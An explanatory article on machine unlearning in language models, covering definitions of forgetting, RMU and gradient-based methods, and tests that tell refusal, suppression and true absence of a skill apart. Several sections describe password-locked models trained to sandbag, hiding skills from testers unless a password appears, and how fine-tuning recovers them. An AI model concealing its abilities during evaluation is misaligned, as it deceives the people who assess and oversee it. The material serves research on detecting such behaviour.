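# Unlearning Skills and Behaviours in AI Models

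## What it means to remove a fact, a skill or a behaviour

Machine unlearning is the practice of changing a trained AI model so that it loses something it learned in training. The early motive was privacy. When a person withdraws consent for the use of their data, the company has to deal with both the data and the model trained on it. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, note that most methods have aimed at particular training samples or facts. Researchers have since applied the same tools to other targets. One is a skill, the ability to do an open-ended class of tasks, such as writing Python, including tasks that never came up in training. Another is a behaviour, or disposition, which is a tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances, whatever else the model can do.

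Most of this work concerns language models, which are programs that take in text and compute the probability of each possible next token (a word or word fragment). To write, a model picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers, usually billions of them, set during training. The training program runs a passage through the model and computes the loss, which measures how improbable the model rated the tokens that actually came next. It then shifts each weight slightly to reduce the loss. Fine-tuning is more training of the same kind on a much smaller collection of text. The weights aren't labelled, so nobody can look up a fact about Concorde and delete it. Most unlearning methods are instead a kind of fine-tuning with an unusual loss.

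Unlearning requires two sets of examples, a forget set that represents what the model should lose and a retain set that represents what it should keep. For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each, and fine-tuned a model on all of them. The task is then to make the model forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. The questions about those authors form the forget set, and the questions about the other invented authors form the retain set. Because the authors never existed, the model can only have learned about them from the fine-tuning.

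### Three requests

Suppose the operator of a model receives three requests: make it forget where Concorde was assembled, make it forget how to write Python, and make it stop agreeing with users when they are wrong.

The answer to the Concorde request is short (Toulouse, and Filton near Bristol), and the model assigns it a probability. Maini and colleagues measure a fact by $P(a|q)^{1/|a|}$, the probability of answer $a$ given question $q$, adjusted for the number of tokens $|a|$ so that a long answer does not look unlikely merely because it is long. If this value falls, the model may have lost only the wording, so they also compare the probability of a paraphrase of the true answer with the average probability of several false ones. A fact is still a small target, because one can write down the statement, some paraphrases and a few things that follow from it, and check them all.

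No such statement exists for the skill of writing Python. A model could lose the date of Python's first release and the name of its inventor and still write a working loop. Making particular programs improbable does not help much either, because users ask for programs that were not in the training data, such as a script that renames photographs by the tide when they were taken. The forget set is only a sample of the skill, and unlearning also has to remove the model's ability to do tasks outside that sample.

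The request about agreement is different again, because it requires changing when the model says "you're right". A user writes that Concorde was built in Seattle, and the model replies that the user is right. When asked neutrally where Concorde was built, the same model answers Toulouse. The model has the fact, so there is no knowledge to remove. It also needs to keep the phrase "you're right", which is the proper reply to many users. A test would need pairs of conversations in which the user is right in one and wrong in the other, so that a model that had stopped agreeing with anybody would fail.

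In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle drew a related distinction between knowing that something is the case and knowing how to do something. He argued that knowing how does not reduce to knowing that. If acting intelligently always required consulting a proposition first, then consulting it intelligently would require consulting another proposition, and so on without end. The distinction helps explain why a model could lose every fact about Python and still be able to program in it. It does little to explain a model's tendency to agree with mistaken users, which is neither kind of knowledge.

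The line between fact and skill also blurs when a procedure is written down. A model can recite the steps for sorting a list like any other fact, but applying them to a new list takes skill. The two are hard to separate in a system that acts only by writing text. For example, the benchmark of Li and colleagues has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biological, cyber and chemical weapons. They wrote some of the cyber questions to measure whether a model can reason about source code and interpret network packets, and they included very simple exploit-writing tasks. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) nevertheless treats the benchmark as a test of forgetting factual knowledge. Li and colleagues also warn that a model with a high score may lack the reasoning to combine its knowledge into the steps of an attack. The score therefore reflects factual knowledge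 and some parts of the skill, but not the whole skill.

Even so, most of the available tests cover facts. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* sorts existing benchmarks into those that target what a model learned in pretraining and those that first fine-tune new material into it. Its examples of the first kind are the Harry Potter books, hazardous knowledge, prominent people and lesser-known historical facts. Results on such benchmarks are evidence about requests like the one on Concorde, but extending them to Python requires further argument.

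### Two definitions of success

When has a model forgotten? In the privacy tradition the answer refers to data. Liu, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Continual Learning and Private Unlearning*, define exact unlearning by the condition

$$A(D_r) =_d R_A(D, A(D), D_f).$$

$D$ is the full training set, $D_f$ is the part to delete, and $D_r$ is the rest. $A$ is the learning algorithm. Training involves chance, so $A(D_r)$ is a distribution over the weights that could result from training on $D_r$ alone. $R_A$ is the unlearning algorithm, which receives $D$, the trained model and $D_f$. The sign $=_d$ means that the two sides have the same distribution, so nobody who inspects the unlearned model could tell it from one that never saw the deleted data. A looser version allows the probability of any outcome to exceed its value under retraining by at most a fixed factor.

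Performing a task badly does not satisfy this condition, as Liu and colleagues explain. Suppose a household robot has learned tasks A and B, and practice at B helps with A. Its owner then asks it to forget A. If it now performs A at random, it does worse than a robot that only ever learned B, so an observer can infer that it once knew A and had to forget it. Liu and colleagues give the example of a robot that helped a patient through medical treatment, where the patient wants to prevent exactly that inference. The example also shows that data deletion can apply to a skill, provided the skill was learned from a labelled set of data. Their method relies on this, and uses extra storage to keep additional models so that a task can later be removed without leaving evidence that it was learned.

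Language models rarely learn a skill or behaviour from a separate, identifiable set of documents. Removing Python from a model in this sense would require finding all the Python in the pretraining text, including tutorials and forum answers, and making the model match one trained without it. For the habit of agreeing with mistaken users, it is unclear which documents to look for.

Work on skills and behaviours therefore mostly uses a capability definition. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) compare it with the privacy definition in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. In the privacy setting, the forget and retain sets divide up the actual training data, whereas in the capability setting they are collections assembled to illustrate unwanted and wanted abilities, and need not have been in the training data. Yao, Xu and Liu (2023) took the same view of harmful answers in *Large Language Model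 Unlearning*. Their examples represent a general concept such as harmfulness, and the effect has to extend to similar prompts that were not used in unlearning. *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning* (2024) gives the practical reason that no realistic forget set could contain all the harmful text a model was trained on. Li and colleagues withhold their own benchmark questions from the unlearning method because they want it to remove a whole distribution of knowledge from limited samples.

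A model can meet one definition of unlearning and fail another. A model that had never read about Concorde might still give Toulouse a fair probability, since Airbus builds aircraft there. Under data deletion, that probability is the correct end state, and pushing it lower is an error. Yao and colleagues say their goal differs from matching a retrained model; they want the output on a forget prompt to deviate from the unwanted output "as much as possible". This seems the better goal for a harmful answer, because it doesn't matter whether an observer can detect that the model used to give it. However, the capability definition has no natural stopping point. Lee and colleagues supply one by training an oracle model, a comparison model that learns from the same data with everything about the target left out.

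Researchers have used the word "unlearning" for behaviours in language models since at least May 2022, when Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, used it for reducing toxic language, unwanted sentiment and repetition in GPT-2. Their method scores the model's own samples and trains it to associate the better ones with a special token. In October 2023, Yao and colleagues described unlearning as "forgetting undesirable misbehaviors", and set *Quark* aside in a footnote because its method needs examples of good output as well as bad. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, explicitly widened the term to mean removing ability on a dataset that exemplifies a behaviour, such as toxicity, or a skill, such as coding. They tried this on coding by switching off selected neurons.

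### The general objective

Behind most of the fine-tuning methods stands one formula, which Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, write as

$$L = L_F + \alpha \cdot L_R.$$

$L_F$ is the forget loss, which falls as the model gets worse at the forget set. $L_R$ is the retain loss, which rises as the model drifts from what it could do before. Training lowers their weighted sum, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the retain loss relative to the forget loss. The right value is hard to guess. Atil and colleagues used an algorithm to find it for unlearning toxicity in four models of similar size, and got 43, 78, 5.7 and 0.41.

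The simplest forget loss comes from running ordinary training backwards. This is gradient ascent: instead of shifting the weights to make a text more probable, one shifts them to make it less so. *Digital Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, associates it with work by Jang and colleagues in 2022. Adding a retain term gives gradient difference, which Maini and colleagues credit to Liu and colleagues and which Lee and colleagues write as

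$$L(\theta) = -L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + L_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, and both terms are the cross-entropy loss of normal training, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. If the model gives "Toulouse" a probability of 0.9, the loss on that token is about 0.1; at 0.01 it is about 4.6, and at one in a million about 13.8. Training lowers $L$, so the minus sign causes unlearning by making training raise this loss. The retain term is the normal loss on text that the model should still handle well, and in this version $\alpha$ is 1.

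The logarithm has no lower bound, so the forget term can keep improving indefinitely while the model collapses. Yao and colleagues saw this when they used gradient ascent alone on OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta. After about 200 batches of harmful examples, the loss had passed 60 but the model still gave harmful answers, so a rising forget loss is poor evidence that the behaviour has gone. After about 1,000 batches, the model answered harmful prompts with blank space and ordinary factual questions with nonsense. Adding normal training on harmless text, which is the retain term of gradient difference, was not enough. They had more success with one term that penalises any change in the model's predicted probabilities on harmless text and another that trains it to give irrelevant replies to the harmful prompts. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) proposes a different forget loss to address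 this collapse.

Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, the method of Li and colleagues, leaves the output probabilities alone and works further in. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, its activations, which the next layer takes as input. Weights stay the same from one text to the next, whereas activations depend on the text. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, a post on the Alignment Forum, puts the idea plainly: scramble the activations on hazardous data, and keep them as they were on everything else. The forget loss is

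$$L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f \sim D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t \in x_f}\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\cdot\mathbf{u}\rVert_2^2\right].$$

$M_{\text{updated}}(t)$ is the list of activations at one chosen layer $\ell$ for token $t$, in the model under training. $\mathbf{u}$ is a random direction of length one, drawn once at the start and then fixed, and $c$ is a number that stretches it. The double bars with the small 2s give the squared distance between the two. The sum runs over all tokens of a forget text $x_f$, division by its length $L_f$ makes an average, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages again over the forget set. So the loss falls as every token of a hazardous text comes to look, at that layer, like the same large, meaningless vector. According to Li and colleagues, later layers then have trouble processing it. The retain loss has the same shape,

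$$L_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_r \sim D_{\text{retain}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t \in x_r}\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t)\rVert_2^2\right],$$

except that the target is now $M_{\text{frozen}}(t)$, the activations of an untouched copy of the original model, and the texts $x_r$, of length $L_r$, come from the retain set. The total is again $L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha \cdot L_{\text{retain}}$. Unlike the loss in gradient ascent, this forget loss has a floor, at zero. The method is also cheap, since it updates only layer $\ell$ and the two layers before it.

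Li and colleagues used biology papers and GitHub documents related to the benchmark's topics as the forget set, and Wikipedia text as the retain set. They had also prepared retain sets closer to the subject, but RMU worked better with clearly different content, presumably because training on related text retaught the hazardous material. Yao and colleagues advise using the same format in both sets (questions with questions, prose with prose), because otherwise the model may learn to react to the format alone. On Zephyr-7B, an open model, RMU lowered accuracy on the biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing gives 25%. Its average score on a broad test of academic subjects fell by only one point, but its scores in virology and computer security fell much further.

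RMU treats every token of a forget text alike, which has side effects. *Improving the Robustness of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) reports that a single token from the forget set can make an RMU model misbehave on an otherwise harmless query. This might be tolerable when removing Python, because Python code is easy to distinguish from other text. RMU is less suited to removing agreement with mistaken users, because the words "you're right" would occur in both the forget and retain sets, and only the preceding conversation would tell them apart. Activations reflect the preceding text, so the loss could in principle separate the cases, but it would then scramble the model's activations just when the user needs a correction.

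Atil and colleagues offer some direct evidence that the forget loss should suit the target. An RMU-style loss aimed at toxic language reduced toxicity by only 2–3%, while a loss they built for the purpose reduced it by 6–24%. Their loss acts on several layers and on directions that a classifier had linked to toxicity. They conclude that knowledge and toxicity need different objectives. However, standard RMU was also almost ineffective on hazardous knowledge in three of their four models, by their own combined score of forgetting and retained ability. Its failure on toxicity may therefore reflect RMU's weakness on those models as much as the difference between knowing something and being disposed to say it.

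## Inability and refusal as definitions of a removed skill

All of these methods try to lower performance on the forget set, and low performance is the usual evidence that they have worked. For a skill, that evidence is ambiguous. Suppose a developer tries to remove a model's ability to write Python, and the model then fails almost every task in a programming test. Four things could have happened.

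A system may fail to produce a working Python program for several reasons. A gate, which is a detector that blocks or reroutes certain requests, may have intercepted the request while leaving the skill in the weights. Gates usually sit in the software around the model, so the request never reaches it, but they can also watch the model's own activations, as in a method called Key Space Detection. The model may also receive the request and decline it, perhaps with a message that it cannot help with code. It may attempt the program and get it wrong, even though a little training would bring the skill back, which is called suppression. Or the skill may be absent, leaving the model no more able to write Python than one that never learned it.

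It is hard to tell from the replies alone which of these it is. A gate can return the same apology as a model that refuses, and a model can withhold a skill by giving wrong answers instead of refusing. Testers can learn more from how much they have to change to get working programs.

If the skill appears as soon as the tester runs the weights without the gate, the gate was blocking it. If the weights alone still fail, the tester can reword the request, add worked examples or prefill the reply, which means writing its first few words, such as "Here is the script", so that the model has to continue from them. If any of these changes works, the model was refusing, because its weights are the same as before. If no prompt works but fine-tuning on a few examples restores the skill much faster than it would teach it to a model that never had it, the skill was suppressed. If fine-tuning is no faster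 than that, the skill is absent.

Whether a skill counts as declined or suppressed depends partly on how good the tester is at finding prompts. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes a model trained to give wrong answers unless the prompt contains a password. Prefilling the reply recovered part of the hidden skill without the password, demonstrations or further training. A tester who had only tried rewording the questions might have called that skill suppressed.

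### What it means for a model to try

The idea that a refusing model still has the skill fits an old analysis of ability, which goes back at least to G. E. Moore in the early twentieth century. On this view, a person can do something if she would succeed if she tried, so a sleeping swimmer still has the ability to swim. Philosophers have since adapted the analysis to machine learning. Roughly, a model can do a task if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it tries. The conditions include the wording of the prompt and the procedure for picking tokens. One favourable set is enough, so failure under a bad prompt doesn't show that the model lacks the ability.

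The word "tries" is difficult to apply because it is unclear whether a network intends anything. The adapted analysis uses a weaker definition, under which a model tries to do a task when aiming at that task best explains its output. One can test this by changing the prompt. If a model that answers 56 to 7 × 8 is trying to multiply, its answer should change for 7 × 9 and stay the same for "seven times eight". A model instructed to reply 56 to everything would fail the first check. Such checks help to exclude right answers that come from luck or from having memorised the test.

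On this account, safety fine-tuning mostly changes how often a model tries a task. The model still has the skill because it would succeed if it tried. A model behind a perfect gate also keeps the skill, even though the model and gate together cannot do the task. Similarly, a vase packed in foam is still fragile, even though it would survive a fall.

The analysis has a problem if a model refuses so completely that no prompt ever leads to an attempt. It may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but it seems odd to credit it with a skill it can never use. Keith Lehrer raised the same problem for people in 1968, using the example of someone with a pathological aversion to red sweets, who would take one if he chose to but cannot bring himself to choose it. One repair is to require that an attempt be available. For a language model, this could mean that it gives a reasonable probability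 to some text that would count as an attempt. Perfect refusal would then amount to inability, but only for those exact weights, because a little fine-tuning could make attempts probable again.

A model that hides a skill by answering badly is harder to classify. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a large model, called Cedar, that was trained to sandbag, or conceal what it can do during a test, by imitating a smaller model unless the prompt contained a password. One question listed musical instruments and pieces of furniture and asked for the number of instruments. With the password, Cedar gave the right answer, 11. Without it, Cedar went through the list in much the same way but arrived at 8, while the smaller model answered 6. Under the test of changed prompts, Cedar would probably seem to be trying, because its answers depend on the question,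 as a weak model's do. The analysis still correctly classes Cedar as able, because it succeeds with the password, but a tester without the password has no direct way to confirm this.

Fine-tuning is also hard to fit into this account. If a model is defined by its weights, fine-tuning produces a different model, so a skill that appears afterwards doesn't prove that the earlier model had it. It is indirect evidence, which is stronger when less training was needed. Judging whether the amount was small requires knowing how much training the skill would take from scratch.

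### A working definition

A workable definition therefore needs a comparison. A skill is absent, relative to a class of elicitation methods and a budget, if none of those methods lifts the unlearned model's performance above that of an oracle model given the same treatment. Elicitation here covers any attempt to bring out the best performance that a model is capable of, by prompting or by further training. In symbols,

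$$P\big(e(M_u)\big) \le P\big(e(M_o)\big) \quad \text{for every } e \in E \text{ that costs at most } B.$$

$M_u$ is the unlearned model and $M_o$ is the oracle, which never learned the skill. $E$ is the class of elicitation methods, $e$ is one of them, and $e(M_u)$ is the unlearned model after $e$ is applied to it. $P$ is the score on tasks that the method did not use. $B$ is the budget, which might be a number of examples or an amount of compute. A real test would also allow a margin for chance.

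Lee and colleagues measure something close to this. They fine-tune the unlearned model on the forget set several times, with a different learning rate (the size of the steps by which training changes the weights) each time, and keep the best score from any run. A single run with a badly chosen learning rate could make the skill seem harder to recover than it is. They fine-tune an oracle the same way. The two models have to be compared after this fine-tuning because, in their experiments, even a model that matched the oracle's outputs almost perfectly relearned faster than the oracle did.

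Suppose a model solves 70% of a set of programming tasks before unlearning, 2% afterwards, and 60% after fine-tuning on fifty examples. The skill could have survived in the weights, or fifty examples could be enough to teach it to any capable model. If the oracle reaches only 8% after fine-tuning on the same examples, the second explanation fails. Unlearning suppressed the skill, and the 52-point gap between the two models measures how much of it remained.

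If the oracle had reached 58% instead, the unlearned model's 60% would be nearly consistent with true removal. But the removal would offer almost no protection, because anyone with fifty examples could restore the skill. This definition of absence concerns only what remains in the weights. The oracle's score measures how hard the skill is to acquire.

It is also better to compare the unlearned model and the oracle with several different numbers of examples, not just one. Both might score 2% with no examples and 70% with fifty thousand, even if one scored much higher than the other in between.

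Experiments by Taylor and colleagues show why a rise in performance is not enough to establish that a model was hiding a skill. When they fine-tuned models on a single correct demonstration, some models that were hiding nothing also improved, in one case by 10 percentage points on difficult science questions. Most models became nearly perfect at noughts and crosses, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could repeat the winning moves from the demonstration. Another model, Oak, hid its skill at capture-the-flag puzzles, which require breaking into a practice computer system to find a secret string. Giving Oak its password raised its score by 13 points, but training it on one demonstration raised the score by about 35. Counting that whole rise as hidden skill would greatly overestimate how much Oak was withholding.

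The drawback of an oracle is the compute needed to train it. Lee and colleagues could train theirs because their models were small, with 100 million parameters in the language experiment. For a large commercial model, an oracle would require a second full training run on carefully filtered data. Testers will usually have to use a substitute, such as another model of similar general ability that is weak at the skill, and the reliability of the result then depends on how closely the substitute matches an oracle.

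### Skills hidden behind a password

If an attempt to recover a skill from an unlearned model fails, the skill may be gone or the method may be weak. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this ambiguity by hiding skills on purpose, so they knew the skills were still there. By their definition, a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and the capability is hidden from anyone who doesn't know such a prompt. A reasonable prompt must not supply the skill itself. For translation from French, they would accept a request to imitate a professional translator, but not a prompt that contains a French–English dictionary.

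To lock a model, the researchers fine-tuned it to give good answers when the prompt began and ended with the password "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" When the prompt had no password or a wrong one (such as "Swordfish are the best fish."), they trained it on answers from a much weaker model. The locked model performed well with the password and imitated the weaker model without it. For programming, they locked a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters to imitate Pythia-1B, which has 1 billion, when the password was missing. They set aside 30% of the 3,837 programming problems for attempts to recover the skill and 20% for measuring the result. They also locked models for mathematics, for explaining the errors in faulty code, and for multiple-choice questions on academic subjects.

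They then tried to unlock the models by fine-tuning them without the password. A single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks that call for a long answer. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, possibly because a one-letter answer carries so little information. Fine-tuning on 512 demonstrations from one area, such as one branch of mathematics, usually unlocked the other areas about as well as using demonstrations from all of them, even when each area had its own password. Transfer between academic subjects was more uneven.

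Recovery was less reliable without good demonstrations. Demonstrations from Llama-7B, a weaker model, raised the locked models above Llama-7B's level but often left them well short of their hidden ability, regardless of the number of demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens evaluations like Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which relied on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

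They also tried to recover the hidden performance without demonstrations, using only a way to check answers. In each of 50 rounds, they had the model write 640 solutions and fine-tuned it on the best 64. This recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining errors. It worked much less well in mathematics, where the locked model produced too few right answers to learn from.

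Locks of this kind may be unusually easy to break because fine-tuning may change a model's behaviour only superficially. To check, Greenblatt and colleagues trained some very small models from scratch with the lock present from the start. These needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock, which was still a small number. The locked models also differ from unlearned models in other ways. They follow a simple rule, and they had recently practised the hidden skill, so it may have been easier to recover than a skill would be after RMU has scrambled the activations. The experiments therefore don't show that every suppressed skill will come back after one demonstration. They are mainly useful as a control. If a test cannot detect a skill that researchers planted in a model, its failure to detect one in an unlearned model is very weak evidence that the skill is gone.

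Later work supports the result about good demonstrations but limits the one about spread. Taylor and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, ran a game in which one team prepared five models, two of which (Cedar and Oak) hid skills, and another team had to identify those two. Both were based on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, ten times the size of the models in the 2024 experiments. Fine-tuning either model on one correct demonstration of a task recovered its hidden performance on that task, though the researchers established this for Oak only after the game ended.

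Training on other tasks had mixed results. Cedar performed below its ability in many areas, and training it on a demonstration for a science question raised its score on the capture-the-flag puzzles by 17 points. Oak performed below its ability only on those puzzles, and training it on demonstrations of other tasks recovered almost none of the skill. This is probably because Oak was already performing at its full ability on the other tasks, so correct demonstrations of them left nothing to recover. This is a serious limitation for testers, who may need demonstrations of a dangerous skill to check that a model has lost it.

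The same team fine-tuned the models to stop refusing harmful requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, but the hidden skills did not return, and scores on most tasks got worse. Earlier studies had unlocked models in this way, often with training data much closer to the test tasks. So a model can stop refusing and still withhold a skill, and refusals and hidden skills need separate checks. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found that further training still removed a reproduced password lock, while a newer model of theirs resisted such training better without losing the hidden skill.

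### Why a test cannot prove inability

Although one success proves that a model has a skill, repeated failures cannot prove that it lacks the skill. Greenblatt and colleagues note that a prompt nobody has found might still bring it out. Testers cannot try every prompt, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{100}$ different prompts of only twenty tokens. The right prompt may also depend on a detail that no tester would think to vary. Oak's password, for example, was the indentation of the tool list in its prompt, where two spaces unlocked the skill and the usual four kept it hidden.

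If a model fails all of 300 tasks drawn at random from a large collection, its success rate on that collection is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. This bound applies only to the prompt format and training that the tester used. Testers cannot draw a random sample from all possible attacks, which include some that nobody has invented yet, and a real attacker would search for an attack that works.

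Fixing a class of methods and a budget narrows the claim that a skill is absent, but doesn't make it provable. "Absent relative to fine-tuning on a thousand examples" still covers every possible set of a thousand examples, and a tester can try only a few. Taylor and colleagues faced this problem in designing their game. They had no reliable way to verify that a lost ability was gone and not hidden, so their rules did not allow a harmless model to have lost more than five points on any of the tests.

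### Which standard to require

Whether a developer should aim for inability or dependable refusal depends mostly on who can change the weights. Once the weights are public, a user can bypass a gate by not running it, and can undo refusal or suppression by fine-tuning. The developer can't recall the files or see what people do with them. Lee and colleagues have such an attacker in mind when they say that refusal training discourages a model from using a skill on common inputs but leaves the skill intact. For public weights, the budget in the definition should be at least as large as a determined attacker's.

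The case for accepting refusal is much stronger when a model runs behind a controlled service, where users can send prompts but cannot touch the weights. Greenblatt and colleagues define possession of a skill by what prompting can draw out. They say this covers what somebody could misuse through such a service, but not what somebody could do with fine-tuning or the weights themselves. The operator can also keep records of requests, close accounts and repair the refusal after an attack gets past it. A company that defends computer networks may need a model that can find security flaws, and the operator can lift the refusal for that customer only if the model still has the skill. Removing the skill also risks damaging related abilities.

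The argument against relying on refusal is that calling it "dependable" makes a claim about untested prompts, and people regularly find new prompts that get past it. How much this matters depends on the harm one success could do. A customer-service model that occasionally writes a Python script does little harm, but a single usable answer about a biological weapon could be a disaster. The easier standard also no longer fits if the weights are stolen, or if an operator lets customers fine-tune the model through its service. Unless the operator screens their training data very well, customers can reverse a refusal or recover a suppressed skill, so the operator should aim for something close to the standard for public weights.

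## Describing a skill by examples

Whichever standard a developer aims for, they start with a dataset. To remove programming, they collect a few hundred or a few thousand examples and treat them as the skill. Most experiments unlearn on some of these examples and test on others, so a poor choice of examples is hard to notice. If the collection holds only short Python functions, the model may lose only the ability to write those and still score zero on the test.

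Li, Sun and Weng (2025) acknowledge in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* that their methods can remove only what a dataset captures. In their experiments on the neurons behind coding, MBPP, a set of short Python problems, represents the skill to remove. The model solves each problem by writing a small function that must pass a few automatic tests. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, represents what the model should keep.

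School mathematics is a sensible skill to protect, because coding and mathematics seem to rely on some of the same neurons, so careless removal of coding should damage mathematics too. But mathematics is only one related skill, and a retain set does little to protect skills it doesn't include. *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* describes a search for harmless questions that a model could answer before unlearning but not after. In the worst case, 98.7% of the test questions got irrelevant or nonsensical replies, and standard benchmarks had missed the damage. Because the search was designed to find failures, this figure is not an estimate of how often an ordinary user would meet one.

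Researchers often add a second coding test, MBPP+, which has 35 times as many test cases as the original MBPP. The extra cases catch programs that pass the original tests by luck, such as a sorting function that works unless the list contains the same number twice. This makes MBPP+ better for showing that a model can program, but not for showing that it can't, because the problems are of the same kind and the stricter marking makes a low score easier to get.

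Before claiming that a model can no longer code, a tester would also have to check whether it can write programs in JavaScript, repair a faulty script, work out what a page of code prints, and write a program that runs to several files. Its results could differ a good deal between these tasks. Feng, Xu and colleagues, in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, found that evaluation results for an unlearning method vary significantly with the tester's choice of task.

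### Forget examples that the model writes itself

A published dataset may also include things the model never learned and leave out things it did learn. In *Reveal and Release*, Xie, Teng and colleagues (2025) therefore had the model write its own forget set. For coding, they kept the problem statements from MBPP, discarded the reference solutions, and had Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, solve the problems. A search program tried different instructions and scored the answers for relevance (how many passed the tests) and diversity (how much they differed from one another and from the answers already collected). Three rounds produced 1,009 distinct solutions, compared with 374 in the original dataset.

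The variety was limited. The winning instruction in the first round was to write a function that takes an integer and returns a string, and the other two were about as narrow. The thousand solutions cover more of the ways the model writes small functions, but they are still answers to MBPP's problems.

To unlearn, Xie and colleagues trained a small add-on to the weights on the forget examples. This add-on makes the model better at such problems, so subtracting it makes the model worse. They also trained an add-on on GSM8K and added it, to restore mathematics. For coding, the final weights were

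$$\Phi = \Phi_0 - 4\,\Delta_F + \Delta_R - 0.4\,\Delta_{F'}.$$

$\Phi_0$ is the original model, and $\Delta_F$ is the first forget add-on. $\Delta_R$ is the mathematics add-on, trained after the first subtraction, and $\Delta_{F'}$ is another forget add-on, trained last. The table gives the share of problems each model solved.

| Method | MBPP | MBPP+ | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.693 | 0.566 | 0.744 |
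| Preference training (DPO) | 0.698 | 0.585 | 0.745 |
| RMU | 0.206 | 0.159 | 0.746 |
| One subtraction, published dataset | 0.019 | 0.013 | 0.652 |
| Reveal and Release | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.651 |

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model to favour one answer over another. Here it had essentially no effect on coding, and Xie and colleagues suspect that MBPP is too small for it. In their own result, the mathematics score fell by more than nine points, about an eighth of its original value, with reported margins of error of only about one point. This contradicts their description of the result as forgetting "without sacrificing performance on unrelated skills".

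The intermediate scores suggest that the two skills are closely tied. The first subtraction reduced coding to 0.053 but also lowered mathematics to 0.596. The mathematics add-on then raised mathematics to 0.682 and doubled coding to 0.106, although GSM8K contains no programming problems. In a second model, Mistral 7B, coding fell to zero while mathematics rose from 0.376 to 0.441. The rise probably occurred because the model had just been trained on GSM8K's training questions. A retained score like this partly measures that training, so it is weak evidence that reasoning in general survived.

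It is also unclear how much the self-written examples helped with coding. A single subtraction based on the published dataset gave nearly the same scores, and the two methods differ in their number of steps as well as their data. Xie and colleagues compared the two kinds of data directly for toxic language and for picking out names in a text, but not for coding. In those two comparisons, the self-written examples did less damage for the same amount of forgetting.

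Picking out names is an easier skill to represent with examples. The model had to stop recognising people in a passage while still recognising organisations, places, dates and concepts. Its score for people, which combines how many names it finds with how many of its answers are right, fell from 0.537 to 0.143. Its score for organisations rose from 0.450 to 0.524, and its score for dates fell from 0.717 to 0.701. The forget and retain sets use the same instructions and differ only in the kind of name, so the examples define the boundary of the skill quite precisely. MBPP's coding problems and GSM8K's maths problems are much further apart, with many kinds of task between them that neither set covers.

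Xie and colleagues overstate their result when they call the zero on MBPP+ "near-complete removal of coding ability". They tested only short Python functions, and they did not try to retrain the skill, so even the ability to write those functions may be suppressed rather than removed.

### Forgetting a tool

Some skills have clearer boundaries. Many language models can use tools, which are outside programs such as a calculator or a database, by writing a request in the format the program expects. *Tool Unlearning for Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Cheng and Amiri, 2025) examines how to make a model forget some of its tools. A hospital might need this when a tool that handles its patient data turns out to be insecure.

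Forgetting a tool means losing the ability to do tasks that depend on it. A model that no longer reproduces its training examples but can still write a working request in other words has not forgotten the tool. If its request closely resembles a training example but fails when run, it may well have forgotten the tool. Methods for deleting texts would give the opposite result in both cases.

Cheng and Amiri set three conditions. Let $f_0$ be the model before it learned any tools, $f$ the model that learned them all, $f'$ the unlearned model, and $g(f,t)$ the amount that model $f$ knows about tool or task $t$. For the tools to forget, $T_f$, the tools to keep, $T_r$, and general tasks, $T_G$, they require

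$$\mathbb{E}_{t\in T_f}[g(f_0,t)-g(f',t)]\ge 0,$$

$$\mathbb{E}_{t\in T_r}[g(f,t)-g(f',t)]=\epsilon,$$

$$\mathbb{E}_{t\in T_G}[g(f_0,t)-g(f',t)]=\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a negligible difference. In words, the unlearned model should know no more about the forgotten tools than it did before tool training, as much as ever about the others, and be as good as before at everything else. Each condition is an average. A model could therefore satisfy the first one while still using one dangerous tool well, provided that it had become bad enough at the rest.

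ToolDelete gives the forget prompts to $f_0$, a model that never learned the tool, and collects its answers. It trains $f$ to give those answers, by either ordinary fine-tuning or preference training, and to keep giving its original answers for the other tools. It then adds a multiple of the difference between the weights of $f_0$ and those of a randomly initialised model, to restore general abilities. Without this last step, the average score on general tasks fell from 23.6 to 17.5 in the fine-tuned version and from 23.1 to 14.3 in the preference-trained one.

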